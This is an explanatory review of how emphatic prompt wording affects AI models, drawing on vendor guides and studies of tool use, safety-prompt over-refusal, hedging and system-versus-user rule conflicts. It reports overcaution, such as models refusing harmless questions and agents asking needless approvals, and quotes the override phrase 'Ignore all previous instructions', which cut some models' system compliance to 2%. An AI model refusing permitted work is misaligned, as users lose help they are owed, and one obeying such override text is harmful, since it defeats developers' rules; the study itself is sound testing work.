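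Newer models can also use a tool too little. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rarely calls a tool for messaging the user mid-task unless the system prompt tells it to. But using the tool for routine narration would defeat its purpose. Anthropic suggests an instruction, written in ordinary lower-case sentences, to call the tool for content the user must read word for word, but not for narration or reasoning.

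### The shorter Claude Code prompt

Anthropic has cut back its own rules for Claude Code. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), staff member Thariq Shihipar reported that the company had removed over 80% of the tool's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

One of the removed rules limited comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. The old prompt told Claude to write none by default and never more than one short line. Shihipar explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would be wrong for users who wanted comments and for unusually complex code that needed a longer explanation. The new prompt tells Claude to write code like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom."

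This replacement changes what the old rule required as well as softening its tone. In a file full of comments, the new rule calls for plenty, while the old one called for almost none. The old rule, as Shihipar quotes it, had no capitals either; it was applied too broadly because it was absolute.

Anthropic also deleted repeated instructions. Earlier models sometimes needed an instruction repeated, or were more likely to follow one near the end of the context, so the system prompt and a tool's description might both explain how to use the tool. Anthropic now puts those instructions only in the tool's description.

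When Anthropic staff read transcripts of their own sessions, they found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments." The conflicting lines came from the system prompt, the user and skills, which are files of instructions that Claude loads for particular jobs. Shihipar writes that Claude can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think harder. Deleting one of the conflicting instructions could therefore help even if the capitals themselves had no effect.

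The result doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis, because Anthropic made several changes at once. It deleted rules and repeats, removed examples of tool use, and moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills, where they are still available when Claude needs them. One change could have lowered the scores while another raised them by as much.

"No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect, and Anthropic published neither the scores nor their margins of error. If the evaluations mainly check whether a program works, they would miss a change in the quality of its comments. The result is still useful evidence that most of the old prompt was unnecessary for coding with these models, but it is weaker evidence that any particular rule did harm.

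Anthropic does not seem to have made the same cut for every model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports system prompts captured from Claude Code with different models. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a 69% cut) and 514 with it off (81%). Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including the rule against comments. A developer who copies the shorter prompt for a less capable model may remove rules that the model still needs.

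### Instructions to check the work

Even a mildly worded rule can make a model do too much. Anthropic generally recommends asking Claude to check its answer before it finishes, and reports that this reliably catches errors, especially in code and math. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which checks its own work without being told. If a prompt still contains a line such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task," the model checks too much.

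Anthropic advises developers to delete these lines for Opus 5 rather than reword them, and reports that doing so saves tokens with no loss in quality. This fits the explanation that the lines add to something the model already does, since rewording them politely would still leave a request for another check.

For long tasks with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends nearly the opposite. It advises developers to tell the model to set up a way of checking its work and to use it at regular intervals. It also recommends giving the checks to subagents, which are separate instances of the model that start without the main agent's history. Anthropic finds that these tend to do better than a model criticizing its own work. The two recommendations may be compatible, because an error in a task that lasts for days has more time to spread. But a developer who moves a prompt from one model to the other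 without testing it could easily end up with too many checks or too few.

Prompts written for one company's model can go wrong in the same way when they are copied to another's. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Branwen describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't suggest even simple corrections to his blog posts. The cause was an old ChatGPT system prompt that the user had pasted into Claude, which made it write almost nothing. This is one anecdote, and Branwen doesn't quote the prompt, so either its content or its wording could have caused the problem.

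### Giving the reason for a rule

Anthropic also recommends explaining why a rule exists. Its example of a less effective instruction is "NEVER use ellipses." The more effective version explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce an ellipsis.

A model could work out from the explanation that it should also avoid other symbols that are hard to pronounce, and that an ellipsis does no harm in a file nobody will hear. Threats or capitals may make the rule seem more important, but they can't help the model decide where it applies.

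Explaining a rule can also lead a model to apply it too broadly. A model told that a speech engine will read its reply might leave out a web address that the user asked for. Anthropic gives no compliance rates for the two versions. The second adds the explanation, but it is also longer and puts "never" in lower case, so a fair test would include a third version with both the explanation and the capitals.

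In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic adds that the model tends to perform better when it is told the purpose of a request. Anthropic also reports that one short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every habit to avoid, and that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. Here too, Anthropic reports its experience without figures.

### OpenAI's advice, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2

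*Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI's guide to its April 2025 model, contains the company's most direct advice on emphasis. OpenAI says capitals, bribes and tips are generally unnecessary and recommends adding them only if a prompt doesn't work without them. If an older prompt contains them, GPT-4.1 may pay attention to the emphasized instruction "too strictly." OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred more freely what the writer meant.

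The guide also describes a form of over-application that counting tool calls would miss. A model told that it must call a tool before responding may invent the tool's inputs or leave them blank when it doesn't have the information. For example, OpenAI's sample customer service agent has a tool that looks up an account by phone number. If a customer asks why their last bill was so high but doesn't give a number, a model that has to call the tool before replying could make one up. OpenAI recommends adding an exception that tells the model to ask for any missing information.

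OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* advises developers to avoid "overly firm language." Its examples are "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and a line about getting "the FULL picture" before replying. OpenAI explains that GPT-5 already tends to be thorough, so these lines can make it call tools too often.

That advice reflects the experience of Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, Cursor found that prompts which had worked with earlier models made GPT-5 call tools too often. After Cursor toned down the demands for thoroughness, the model got better at deciding when to rely on its own knowledge. Anthropic describes a very similar problem with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but Cursor's demands for thoroughness were requests for more work as well as a form of emphasis.

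OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* later made the advice a general principle. Developers should save words such as ALWAYS, NEVER and must for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules or fields required in every reply. For matters of judgment, such as when to search, OpenAI recommends decision rules. One example limits needless searches by having the model start with a single broad search. It searches again only for specific reasons, such as a missing fact or a request for a complete list, and not to improve its phrasing.

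OpenAI doesn't always advise less pressure. The table adds recommendations from its notes on GPT-5.1, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models.

| Model | Tendency that OpenAI reports | Suggested change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Overdoes its research when told to be thorough | Avoid firm calls for thoroughness |
| GPT-5.1 | Can be too concise | Stress persistence and completeness |
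| GPT-6 Astra | Tests small code changes more than they need | Explain when testing is enough |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Is already concise | Reconsider instructions such as "be concise" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May stop and wait for confirmation | Tell it to keep working within the task |

The guide to GPT-6.2 gives no advice about capitals or bribes. Its sample coding prompt begins by asking the model, "above all," to "be thorough" in producing correct code, which resembles the wording that OpenAI had discouraged for GPT-5. However, the GPT-6.2 request is about the quality of the finished code, while the GPT-5 wording was about gathering information. Given this difference, and because the models were released more than a year apart, neither request is good evidence about how the other model would respond.

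OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in skills and in files such as AGENTS.md, where developers keep rules for coding agents, so the instruction that causes trouble may be outside the system prompt. Unclear or conflicting guidance in one of these files can make the model stop early. OpenAI suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the line that made it pause. This is an easy way to find a forgotten rule, but a model's explanation of its own behavior may be wrong, so the developer should also delete the line and see whether the problem goes away.

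OpenAI's advice on repetition has changed as well. For GPT-4.1, it recommended putting instructions before and after a long document because this worked better than either position alone. For GPT-5.5, it recommends putting most guidance about a tool in that tool's description, as Anthropic now does in Claude Code. Repeating an instruction after a long document may still help the model find it, but repeating a short tool rule mainly gives developers another line to keep consistent.

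### Why the sample prompts still use capitals

Both companies use strong wording in their sample prompts. Anthropic's samples include "you MUST read the file before answering" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points." OpenAI's sample coding prompt for GPT-4.1 states in capitals that the problem can definitely be solved without the internet, and calls insufficient testing the "NUMBER ONE" way to fail.

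Some of these lines are easy to reconcile with the advice. Anthropic's rule about reading files uses MUST, but it applies only when the user mentions a specific file. The line about bullet points is harder to defend, since formatting is a matter of judgment. Anthropic warns that the block containing that line can suppress structure the content needs on Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats less than earlier models.

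OpenAI used its sample coding prompt to get its highest GPT-4.1 score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Three reminders that it recommends for all agents raised the model's score by close to 20%. They told the model to keep going until the problem was solved, to use tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. If the final score was the 55% that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.1, the earlier score was about 46% for a relative gain or 35% for a gain in percentage points.

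Either would be a large gain, but neither would show that capitals help. The reminders put words such as MUST and NOT in capitals, but they also add new instructions, and OpenAI reports no score for the same reminders in lower case. The planning reminder alone raised the score by 4%, and it changes what the model does by asking for a written plan.

SWE-bench also can't reveal much over-application. Every task is a software problem that needs fixing, so an instruction never to stop before solving it nearly always applies. In an ordinary conversation, the user might want a quick opinion or might have left out a detail that only they know. An agent with the same instruction could then spend many tool calls on work the user didn't want.

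A rule that fires too often is sometimes worth accepting. For agents that handle payments, Anthropic offers a block of text that forbids Claude to send money itself, even when a person has approved the payment. The rule will block some legitimate transfers, but one wrong transfer may do far more harm than many delayed ones. Anthropic tells developers to leave out two sentences of the block if the agent is supposed to make payments, and to test the block on their own tasks because it can change how Claude handles ordinary work. It also notes that the text doesn't enforce anything, so a person should still approve each call to a tool that can move money.

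### Counting missed and needless calls

All this advice rests on reports from the companies that make the models. They see far more prompts than outside researchers do, and two competitors independently reported the same problem with old prompts, which makes the reports more credible. But the few numbers they publish measure the effect of several changes together. Neither Anthropic's advice about "CRITICAL: You MUST" nor OpenAI's about "Be THOROUGH" includes the rates of missed and needless tool calls under each wording.

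A developer can measure both rates with two sets of requests, as in the earlier search example. Four versions of the rule would separate softer wording from a clearer condition:

- the original emphatic rule
- the same rule in plain wording
- the emphatic rule with a clearer condition
- the plain rule with the clearer condition

If the second version does as well as the fourth, softening was enough. If the third does, the problem was the condition, and the capitals were harmless. The developer should also check the inputs to each call, because a call with an invented phone number is an error even if the request needed the tool.

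Such a test needs more requests than most developers would try by hand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the needless-call rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of requests per wording is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop from 20% to 10% takes about 196 requests that don't need the tool, plus a separate set that do. Using the same requests with every wording can reduce the number. The developer would also have to repeat the test for each new model, since the guides give different advice even for models released a few months apart.

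## Strict safety wording, refusals and hedging

A firm safety rule can make a model refuse harmless requests, just as a firm rule about a tool can cause needless calls. Many developers begin the system prompt with a few sentences telling the model to refuse anything dangerous. They write this safety prompt for a small share of requests, but the model processes it before every request.

### How safety prompts affect harmless questions

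Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, measured the effect on eight open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They had GPT-3.5 write 100 pairs of questions that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. Each model answered every question 20 times with each of three safety prompts and 20 times without one. The safety prompts were Meta's official prompt for Llama 2, a shortened version of it, and Mistral's official prompt. The table shows the results for Meta's full prompt, as percentages of questions.

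| Model | Harmful, answered: no prompt | Harmful, answered: with prompt | Harmless, refused: no prompt | Harmless, refused: with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Code Llama | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral 0.2 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

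On average, the prompt lowered the share of harmful questions answered from 37% to 5% and raised the share of harmless questions refused from 1% to 8%. For most of these models, the drop in harmful answers is worth the extra refusals. Llama 2's safety training already made it refuse every harmful question, so the prompt only made it refuse more harmless ones.

The figures for harmless questions probably overstate how often a user would meet a refusal. They appear to count any question that the model refused at least once in 20 tries. If a model refused each question just 1% of the time, it would refuse about 18% of them at least once:

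1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

However, the harmless questions were easy cases. Zheng and colleagues dropped every pair in which GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, and they checked the rest by hand. Requests that sound dangerous but aren't would probably have drawn more refusals.

### Why a safety prompt affects every request

A safety prompt could help a model recognize harmful requests, or the model might already recognize them and the prompt might just make it more likely to refuse. To decide between these explanations, Zheng and colleagues recorded the numbers that each model's top layer computed for the last token before the reply. They compressed these numbers to two dimensions to plot each question as a point.

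Without a safety prompt, a straight line already separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a prompt didn't separate them noticeably better, which counts against the first explanation. All three prompts moved the points for both harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, usually toward the region where the model refused more often.

The researchers describe this region with a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome:

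log-odds of refusal = w · g(x) + b

Here x is the model's internal state, g(x) is a compressed version of it and b is a constant. The vector w is the refusal direction, along which refusal becomes more likely. A prompt that moves x along w multiplies the odds of a refusal.

Suppose a safety prompt adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal for every request, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A harmful request that the model refused 70% of the time would now be refused 95% of the time. For an obviously harmless request, the refusal rate would rise from 1% to 7%. The increase would be largest for a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, because the model was already unsure whether to refuse it. Its refusal rate might rise from 20% to 65%.

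The shift was most noticeable for harmful questions, which helps explain why most of the models gained more than they lost. The plots show only that the shift and the refusals were correlated, in small models that are now old.

Zheng and colleagues got closer to testing cause and effect by training a safety prompt to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones the opposite way. When they started from Meta's prompt, training reduced compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%. The models' general performance didn't suffer, as it might have if they had begun refusing ordinary requests. But the trained prompt consists of numbers, not words, so a developer can't get the same result by editing a sentence.

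Later work has kept the idea of a refusal direction but differs on whether there is only one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), cited in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, cited in *RefusalGuard* (2026), describe refusal using "concept cones", which cover a range of directions. Both papers are about refusal in general, so they don't show whether "NEVER" pushes a request further along a refusal direction than "don't" does.

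### Short, principled and rule-based safety prompts

If firm language spreads caution, a long list of prohibitions should cause more needless refusals than a mild paragraph. A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment and safety found nearly the reverse. It compared three system prompts:

- a minimal one of four short sentences, asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse unsafe requests briefly
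- eight principles, such as respect for privacy
- about thirty lines of rules, many of which began with "Do not"

The student tested these prompts alone and in every combination, and compared them with no system prompt. The two small reasoning models in the main test were a version of DeepSeek-R1 with little safety training and RealSafe-R1, which had additional safety training. Each run included 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, plus 100 questions from MMLU-Pro to check general ability. Fifty of the harmless requests came from a set of especially hard cases, such as how to write a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter.

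Every system prompt made the DeepSeek model refuse far more of the harmful requests. With suitable prompts, its refusal rate on these requests came within 5% of RealSafe's. It also refused about half as many of the hard harmless requests as RealSafe did, and between a fifth and a tenth as many of the other harmless requests. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the hard harmless requests, so a stricter prompt could hardly have raised that rate.

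The minimal prompt caused the most over-refusal in the DeepSeek model. The student thinks the prompt was so vague that the model erred on the side of refusing. This is plausible, because the longer prompts included instructions for unclear cases, such as asking about the user's intent (in the principles) and helping with the safe part of a mixed request (in the rules). But combinations that included the minimal prompt also tended to cause more over-refusal, even though the added rules should have made the instructions less vague. The short instruction to refuse may itself have been the problem.

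Chance could also explain the result. Each prompt was tried on a total of 150 hard harmless requests over three runs. At refusal rates near 50%, a gap between two prompts would have to be about 11 percentage points to be convincing, and the student reported large variation between runs. There was no clear difference between principles and rules.

The pattern also didn't hold for larger models. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, system prompts generally increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, but the minimal prompt no longer stood out. On the hard harmless requests, the principles caused the fewest refusals with GPT-4o and Claude, and the rules caused the fewest with Gemini.

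### Strict tone and strict content

These prompts differ in content as well as tone. In 2025 and 2026, researchers don't seem to have run a test that varied only the tone of a safety rule and counted refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Without such a test, they can't separate the effect of strict tone from the effect of strict content.

Such a test would need wording that changes the emphasis without changing the meaning. "NEVER explain how to make a weapon under ANY circumstances" is more emphatic than "Don't explain how to make a weapon," but "under any circumstances" also rules out exceptions that the plain version might allow, such as a history student's question about medieval swords. "DON'T explain how to make a weapon" would be a fairer comparison.

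It would also need about 585 harmless requests per wording to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 5%, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Borderline requests are more practical, since about 290 per wording are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%.

For now, a developer has better reason to work on what a safety rule covers than on how stern it sounds. Anthropic publishes a block of text for applications that may receive questions about medicine doses. One version applies only to medicine that the user explicitly says is for a child, and it exempts requests from healthcare professionals. Another adds that adults asking about their own medicine should be told the standard dose as usual. The wording is calm throughout and specifies which similar requests the rule does not cover.

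A calmly worded rule can still make Claude refuse harmless questions. In one version of the block, Claude must not give a dose to someone who mentions emotional distress or "a difficult experience," and should talk about the distress instead. That rule could cover someone who mentions a hard week at work and asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. Such refusals may be justified because a wrong answer to a person in danger could be fatal, but they result from the rule's breadth, not its tone.

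### Demands for a straight answer

Firm wording can also make a model less cautious. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high school freshman's first paper, tested whether a commanding prompt reduces hedging, such as "it depends" and "perhaps". The author asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 questions. Half were factual, such as who wrote Hamlet, and half asked for opinions, such as whether remote work is better than office work.

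Each model received each question in three forms, for 900 replies in total. The first form was the question alone, the second added an invitation to share "any caveats or nuances", and the third added a demand for a straight answer with "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in every reply from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment). The table gives the average scores.

| Replies | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
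|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all questions | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all questions | 1.99 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all questions | 1.53 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

For opinion questions, the paper reports an effect size (Cohen's d) of 2.67. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers commonly call anything above 0.8 large. But the 2.67 figure compares the demand with the invitation to add caveats, which itself increased hedging. Compared with the question alone, the demand lowered the average score by 1.16 points, an effect size of about 1.6. With 150 replies in each group, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

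The models hedged so little on factual questions that there was almost nothing to reduce, but the invitation raised their average score from 0.07 to 0.81. One model gave the boiling point of water and added that it changes with atmospheric pressure. All three models hedged heavily on the number of continents, which is fair because the answer depends on the convention.

The paper's own figures show that the three models started out close together, scoring between 0.80 and 0.89 when they received the question alone. Claude differed from the other two in how strongly it responded to the invitation to hedge. The paper describes Claude as the most cautious model by default and argues that the models converged under pressure from different baselines, but the baselines it cites are averages over all three forms of the question, including the invitation to hedge.

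A larger problem is that the demand specified what to leave out. A model that drops qualifiers after reading "no qualifiers" is following an instruction, and it might have done the same if the user had asked politely. The author acknowledges that the three forms differ in content as well as tone. A future test could isolate tone by comparing the demand with a polite request for an answer without qualifiers.

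The author also notes that each model answered each form of a question only once, that all three models were lightweight, and that GPT-4o-mini graded its own replies along with the others. A person who scored 100 of the replies matched its scores exactly 67% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. These weaknesses make the exact scores uncertain, but they are unlikely to have produced such a large drop in all three models.

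The study also measured only style, so it can't show whether the straight answers were right, and a user may trust a confident answer too much. When asked whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude answered no, then added, unprompted, that it had removed the qualifiers because the user wanted none, and that doing so "was misleading." None of the other 899 replies included such self-criticism, though Gemini sometimes explained why it wouldn't follow the demand.

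Firm instructions increased caution in Zheng and colleagues' study and reduced it in the hedging study. This difference is easy to explain if the models were mainly responding to what the instructions asked for, which was refusal in the first study and directness in the second. Neither study suggests that a firm tone makes a model more cautious regardless of what the instruction is about.

### Cautious rules that add up

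An agent can be too cautious without refusing anything. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section called "Keep caution from piling up" for agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. The name suggests that instructions can together make an agent too cautious even if none is excessive alone. Some of the guide's remedies involve removing lines from the system prompt or from the notes and rules the agent carries.

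A sample instruction in Anthropic's general guide, written for Claude Opus 4.6, encourages the model to edit files and run tests freely but tells it to ask before doing anything hard to reverse. Under that rule alone, an agent could make a payment once the user agreed, but the payments block described earlier forbids it even then. An agent given both could ask for permission, receive it and still decline to pay.

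The combination can disable a safeguard. Some payment tools show a person the request and wait for approval, but only after the agent calls the tool. The payments block prohibits Claude from making that call, so the person never sees the request. Anthropic points this out and suggests adding a separate tool that queues payments for a person to release. Softer wording wouldn't fix the problem, because an agent that followed the rule still couldn't request approval.

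Developers may also find it hard to remove a cautious rule once a session has started. On Fable 5.2, a request can fail if the software changes the system prompt or an earlier message and then sends back the model's previous thinking. Anthropic therefore advises developers to edit prompts only for new conversations and to put any mid-conversation change in the newest turn. The old rule then stays in the context, so the correction should clearly identify the rule it replaces.

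## Emphatic system rules against user requests: a test of 25 pairs of wordings

Developers often word system rules strongly because they expect some users to ask for the opposite. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested whether the strong wording helps. They gave eight open models one rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user message, varied the wording of both, and recorded which rule each model followed.

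### The 41 conflicts and the ten wordings

The rules concern the form and style of a reply. One pair sets valid JSON against plain English, and others set past tense against present tense, bulleted lists against numbered ones, or an opening "Hello" against an opening "Greetings". A program checks whether the reply follows each rule. Some checks are simple, such as reading the first word, while others compute a score and compare it with a cutoff. For formal tone, the program mainly counts how many possible contractions the reply spells out in full. Balp-Straffon and colleagues audited these checks against actual replies and revised 19 of the 41.

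They combined each pair of rules with 50 tasks, such as explaining how photosynthesis works. They also ran each pair in both arrangements, so each rule was in the system prompt half of the time. The table shows the text they added to the rules.

| Source | Wording | Text added to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| System | Bare | None |
| System | Must comply | "You must comply" with the instruction, "regardless of what the user asks" |
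| System | Locked authority | The configuration is "locked and takes absolute priority over any user input"; "Do not deviate under any circumstances" |
| System | Identity | The rule is "core to your identity" |
| System | Safety | The rule is for "safety and policy compliance", and violations will be flagged |
| User | Plain | None |
| User | Update | "The system instructions have been updated" |
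| User | Helpfulness | "To be most helpful, please follow this requirement" |
| User | Override | "Ignore all previous instructions" |
| User | Pleading | "Please, this is really important to me" |

Each of the 25 pairs of wordings appeared in 4,100 prompts, for a total of 102,500 conflicts per model. Another 12,300 prompts served as controls. Some contained one rule, in either the system prompt or the user message, and the rest put both rules in one user message. None of the ten wordings uses capitals or repeats the rule.

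### System compliance and the System Authority Delta

The system compliance rate is the share of replies to conflicting prompts that follow the system's rule and not the user's. A reply that follows neither counts as a failure.

This rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the system's rule also comes first, and a model might follow the first of two rules wherever it appears. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore compare it with the control in which both rules are in one user message. They call the difference the System Authority Delta (SAD):

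SAD = S − F

S is the system compliance rate when the system rule is bare, and F is the share of replies that follow the first rule when both rules are in the user message. The invented numbers below show the calculation for one pair of rules, with 100 tasks for each arrangement of the two rules.

| First rule | Followed when it is in the system prompt | Followed when both rules are in the user message |
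|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON | 30 | 20 |
| Answer in plain English | 90 | 60 |
| Average | 60% | 40% |

The SAD is 60 − 40 = +20 percentage points, so this model is more likely to follow the first rule when it comes from the system prompt. The model also tends to choose plain English wherever the rule appears. A tester who tried only the first row would conclude that the model obeys the system prompt 30% of the time, and one who tried only the second would conclude 90%. Averaging the two rows keeps this tendency from being mistaken for obedience to the system prompt.

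A model can have a negative SAD and still obey the system prompt in most conflicts. If another model had the same 60% system compliance but followed the first rule 75% of the time in the control, its SAD would be −15 points.

Moving a rule into the system prompt also puts the two rules in separate messages, which alone can change which rule the model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *Position, Role or Label?* that 14 open models strongly favored the first of two conflicting lines in one message, but much less so when the lines were in separate messages. Part of a negative SAD could therefore come from separating the rules rather than from the system role.

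### How the eight models differed

When given a single rule with no conflict, every model complied at least 94% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cutoffs for scored rules partly by how well those cutoffs classified the same replies, but the models could clearly follow the rules. When the rules conflicted, compliance with the system rule ranged from 10% to 96%.

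| Model | SAD (points) | Replies that comment on the conflict | Replies with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 | 15.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 | 34.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 | 5.9% | 6.9% |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the first three models hierarchy-respecting and the last three anti-hierarchy. Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure because it has no separate system role. The software joins the system text to the user's message, which makes the conflict prompts very similar to the control prompts. As expected, the model's SAD is close to zero.

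That model commented on the contradiction in about a third of its replies. The researchers describe its eventual choice of side as roughly a coin flip, but a SAD near zero doesn't establish that, because a model that followed the first rule 90% of the time in both setups would also have a SAD of zero.

The SAD rises with size among the three Gemma 4 models, but Llama-3.3-70B did almost as badly as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so size alone doesn't ensure a high SAD. Training probably matters more. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above user messages, and its 20-billion-parameter version has the second-highest SAD.

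### What the wordings changed

The locked-authority wording raised gpt-oss-20b's system compliance by 27 points compared with the bare rule. Each figure is based on thousands of prompts, so chance can't explain a gain that large. The same wording made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe both Llama models as insensitive to how the system's rule was framed. Gemma-4-31B had high system compliance with all 25 pairs of wordings, so stronger wording could not raise it much.

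Of the user wordings, "Ignore all previous instructions" lowered compliance with the system rule most, averaged over the eight models. It cut compliance to 2% or less in both Llama models, however the system rule was worded. The three models that respected the instruction hierarchy showed no comparable drop, and the other three were in between.

Pleading was therefore weaker on average than an order to disregard the system prompt. Gemma-4-31B mostly kept to the system's rule even when the user pleaded. Llama-3.1-8B usually sided with the user without any plea. It followed the system in 10% of all its conflicts, so if its rate was 2% with the override, it averaged 12% with the other four user wordings:

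(5 × 10% − 2%) / 4 = 12%

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) also found no benefit from emotional wording. In its test, users pushed eight models toward a particular answer over several turns. The models adopted the answer 15.0% of the time when the user just repeated it and 13.2% of the time when the user added emotional language. This is only indirect evidence about pleading, because the users were arguing for an answer and not against a developer's rule.

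### Does emphasis help only models that already favor the system prompt?

The contrast between gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B suggests that emphatic system rules work mainly on models that already give the system prompt extra weight. Llama's low starting point can't fully explain the contrast. A gain of 27 points multiplies the odds of compliance by at least three, wherever it starts. If the locked wording had tripled Llama's odds as well, a rate of 12% would have risen to 29%:

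3 × 0.12/0.88 ≈ 0.41, and 0.41/1.41 ≈ 0.29

Emphasis should help most when a model favors the system prompt but still often fails to follow it. A stronger preference for the system prompt therefore doesn't always mean a larger gain. Gemma-4-31B has the highest SAD but had little room to improve.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found a similar ceiling when it varied the verb in a rule from "must" to "should" to "recommend". The gpt-oss, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 models complied nearly all the time with every verb, while Grok and DeepSeek complied far less when the verb was weaker than a command. The gpt-oss family responded strongly to wording in the other experiment but not at all in this one, which suggests that sensitivity to emphasis depends on the task as well as the model.

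A larger problem is that the locked wording adds information. A bare "respond in JSON" doesn't indicate whether JSON is a requirement or a default that users may change, so a model could reasonably treat a user's request for plain English as a permitted change. That interpretation no longer fits once the system prompt states that its configuration takes absolute priority over user input. The word "locked" also contradicts any later claim by a user that the system instructions have been updated.

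The must-comply wording has the same problem, because "regardless of what the user asks" also gives the system rule priority over the user's request. A statement of priority can be enough without emphasis, as it was for Ozer and Nti's coding agents.

Two more system wordings would help separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of stating which instruction takes priority. One would state the priority calmly, for example "If the user asks for a different format, keep using JSON." The other would be emphatic without stating a priority, for example "RESPOND IN JSON!" If the calm wording alone produced the 27-point gain, developers could state the priority without the stern language.

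Even then, two models would be weak evidence for a general rule. The models differ in how much they favor the system prompt. Also, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it can work out which instruction has priority before it replies, while Llama-3.1-8B answers directly. Either difference could explain why only one of them responded to the locked wording.

The experiment also can't detect when a model applies a rule too broadly, because it counts every reply that follows the system's rule in a conflict as a success. For example, a model told that "Respond in English" is locked might refuse a user who asks for a Spanish translation.

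### Reading the winner from inside the model

When Llama-3.1-8B follows the user, the system's rule may have had little effect on its internal processing, or the model may represent the conflict and still follow the user. To investigate, Balp-Straffon and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes, at the last token of the prompt. They then trained linear probes to predict from these activations whether the reply would follow the system or the user. A linear probe is a simple classifier that bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations.

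They compared three probes. One uses the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes:

d = μₛ − μᵤ

Another adjusts that difference for how much the activations vary within each outcome:

m = Σ⁻¹(μₛ − μᵤ)

Here μₛ is the average when the system wins, μᵤ is the average when the user wins, and Σ is a matrix that describes the variation. The adjustment gives more weight to combinations of activations that differ reliably between the outcomes, even if the difference is small. The third probe uses logistic regression, which Zheng and colleagues used to find a refusal direction.

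The researchers scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's accuracy on each outcome, so guessing scores 50%. The plain difference reached 81%, logistic regression 92% and the adjusted difference 97%, each at its best layer. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 49%.

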